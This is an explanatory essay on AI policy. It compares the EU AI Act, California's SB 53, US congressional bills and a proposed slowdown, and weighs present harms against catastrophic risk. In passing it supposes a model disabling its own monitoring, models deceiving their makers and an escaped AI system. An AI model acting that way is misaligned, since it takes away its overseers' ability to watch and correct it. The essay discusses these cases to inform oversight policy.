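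This distinction matters because the AI Futures Project mostly wants to restrict development. The group says it expects the big companies' own models to become dangerous first and doesn't propose banning open models while leaving those companies alone. Rules for leading companies, or a treaty between countries, could then reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

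If that worked, the conflict between the two kinds of protection would be smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it would not disappear. Somebody would need the authority to inspect data centres and punish companies that broke the rules, which would itself concentrate power. A slowdown would also delay better defensive tools, and it would not help people wrongly billed by a simple program.

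### Measures that help in either case

Some policies are useful whether or not AI remains an ordinary technology. The joint statement in Asterisk supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside government. It also opposes giving AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents.

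Incident reporting is useful in both cases because small failures often reveal a larger fault. If a welfare agency has to report every decision that a tribunal overturns, a regulator can see that forty separate appeals involve the same rule, and can have it changed. If an AI company has to report that a model disabled its own monitoring, other companies can look for the same behaviour before a more capable model does it. Most public collections of AI incidents rely on news stories, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so they miss incidents journalists don't hear about. A reporting law would still miss failures that nobody inside the organisation recognises, and it would need penalties for failing to report.

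Transparency helps people who disagree about the future find out who is right. When companies publish their safety tests and results, outsiders can check whether models are becoming more reliable or better at deceiving their makers. The same information helps a hospital decide whether to buy a model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they share the other camp's fear of one happening in secret, because nobody outside the company could respond.

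Stronger infrastructure helps even when no one knows who or what is attacking. A power company that can restore its network from clean backups is better protected against a teenager, a foreign army and an escaped AI system. A firm that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used a chatbot. This protection is weakest against a superhuman AI system, the adversary the AI Futures Project fears most, because such a system might find a way around it. Backups also don't help someone wrongly told that they owe a debt. For that person, resilience means free legal advice and an agency that stops collecting while it checks. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said they should have made clearer that resilience is also meant for diffuse harms like this.

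Although these measures seem widely acceptable, governments haven't adopted more of them, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame on the way American government works. Resilience takes new laws, steady funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. Resilience also puts the cost on the public instead of on the companies that created the risk, which many people find less satisfying.

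In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues that governments have a selfish reason to prevent AI accidents. Jackson expects damaging accidents to become routine, most of them far smaller than a national catastrophe. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefit minus the damage from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a second starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20. The first is 120 ahead when the second starts, but the gap shrinks by 20 a year and closes after six years. The figures are invented, and the second country might not get six years if the first used its lead to dominate the others.

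### Rules about uses and rules about models

Lawmakers also have to decide what should trigger a rule. Use-based rules cover AI used for sensitive purposes, even if the software is simple. Capability-based rules cover powerful models regardless of how people use them, and AI companies' own safety thresholds work in much the same way.

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both particular uses of AI and general-purpose models. The high-risk uses listed by the European Commission include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing evidence for the police and deciding who gets credit. Providers of these systems will have to assess risks, use good data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The rules for general-purpose models include extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" because they are very capable or widely used. The law presumes that a model has the relevant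 capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code that helps companies comply singles out four of these risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys will follow in August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able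 to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The EU can therefore already police the most powerful models, while its protection against biased hiring software, a harm with much better evidence, is still a year away.

The amendment also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack adequate safeguards. The regulation states that developers may still build the underlying ability to generate images. This is a clear example of a use-based rule, since it bans a crude app that undresses people in photographs but allows a far more powerful image generator with good safeguards.

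California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is based on capability. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. Its thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, apply to a single incident, so they leave out harm that builds up over thousands of small ones.

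The table compares how these rules would apply to several harms.

| Harm | EU high-risk uses | EU models with systemic risk | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False welfare debts from a simple formula | Probably missed | Missed | Missed |
| Biased hiring software | Covered from December 2027 | Missed if the software is narrow | Missed |
| A feed that favours hostile posts | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A chatbot that deepens its users' despair | Missed | Possibly covered | Missed |
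| Weapons advice from a leading chatbot | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Weapons designs from a specialised biology program | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A false alarm from a military warning system | Exempt | Exempt | Missed |

The EU's AI Act probably wouldn't cover the income averaging in the first row, even though reclaiming welfare benefits is on its list of high-risk uses. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results, and it excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A government that wanted to prevent another Robodebt would do better to regulate all automated decisions.

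The biology program falls outside both capability-based laws for a different reason. They cover only models with general abilities, so a program with one deadly skill can be excluded however good it is at that skill. Computing power is also only a proxy for ability. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold may be able to do what once required a model above it.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess the risks of their feeds, and California has a separate law on companion chatbots. No AI law of either kind deals with firms hiring fewer beginners. That is a matter for education, tax and unemployment insurance policy.

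The three main AI bills before the US Congress in December 2026 also focus on advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a particular dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further by stationing government evaluators inside the companies and making developers pay for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

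Requiring approval before release would do little about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory, where both camps fear a secret intelligence explosion, though evaluators on the premises might notice one. The three bills concentrate on advanced models, so they would probably not cover simple welfare software or most feed algorithms. None of the three is close to becoming law, and an earlier House bill shows how hard passage can be. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections and that Republican leaders were also sceptical.

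### Comparing a certain loss with an unlikely disaster

A government with a limited budget may still have to choose between reducing present harms and guarding against possible catastrophes. One common method is to compare the expected savings from each option, calculated by multiplying the size of the loss by the reduction in its probability.

Suppose AI errors cost a country 1,000 every year, and a programme of audits would prevent 10% of that, saving 100 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost 1,000,000. The expected loss from disaster is 10,000 a year, ten times the certain loss from errors. If the same budget could reduce the chance of disaster by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%, the expected saving would also be 100 a year (0.0001 × 1,000,000).

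The two programmes are tied, even though one problem is ten times as large, because the smaller problem is ten times as easy to reduce. Researchers call this "tractability". If the disaster programme reduced the chance by one fiftieth, it would save 200 and be the better choice. If it reduced the chance by only one thousandth, it would save 10, and the audits would be ten times as valuable. People who agree about the size of both dangers can therefore still disagree about which programme to fund.

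Tractability is also much easier to estimate for audits than for disaster prevention. An agency can plant known errors among its cases and measure whether audits catch more of them. Nobody can observe a fall in the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.99%, since over a century it would only reduce the expected number of disasters from 1 to 0.99. That estimate has to come from judgement about indirect signs, such as whether attackers still get into a test network after its defences have improved.

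Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI catastrophes. They argue that the 1% has no sound basis either, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive it from. They add that a policy might even increase the risk. In the example, if restricting access weakened defenders and raised the chance of disaster from 1% to 1.01%, the policy would cost 100 a year instead of saving it.

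This is a strong objection to treating the answer as exact. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to set a budget, and spending nothing on catastrophes is right only if the danger is tiny or nothing can reduce it. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption would change the decision. Here, the disaster programme is better if it reduces its problem by more than a tenth of the percentage by which the audits reduce theirs.

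Measures that help with both dangers are less sensitive to mistaken estimates of their effects. If incident reporting prevented 5% of the yearly errors and reduced the chance of disaster by one two-hundredth, it would save 50 from each, or 100 in total, the same as each of the other two programmes. If its effect on disasters were a tenth of what was expected, it would still save 55, while a programme aimed only at disasters would save 10 in the same case.

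The comparison also assumes that the two problems are separate. If the accumulative account is right and everyday failures make a society less able to survive a shock, the audits might also reduce the chance of disaster. If they lowered it by even one hundredth, they would save 200 a year instead of 100.
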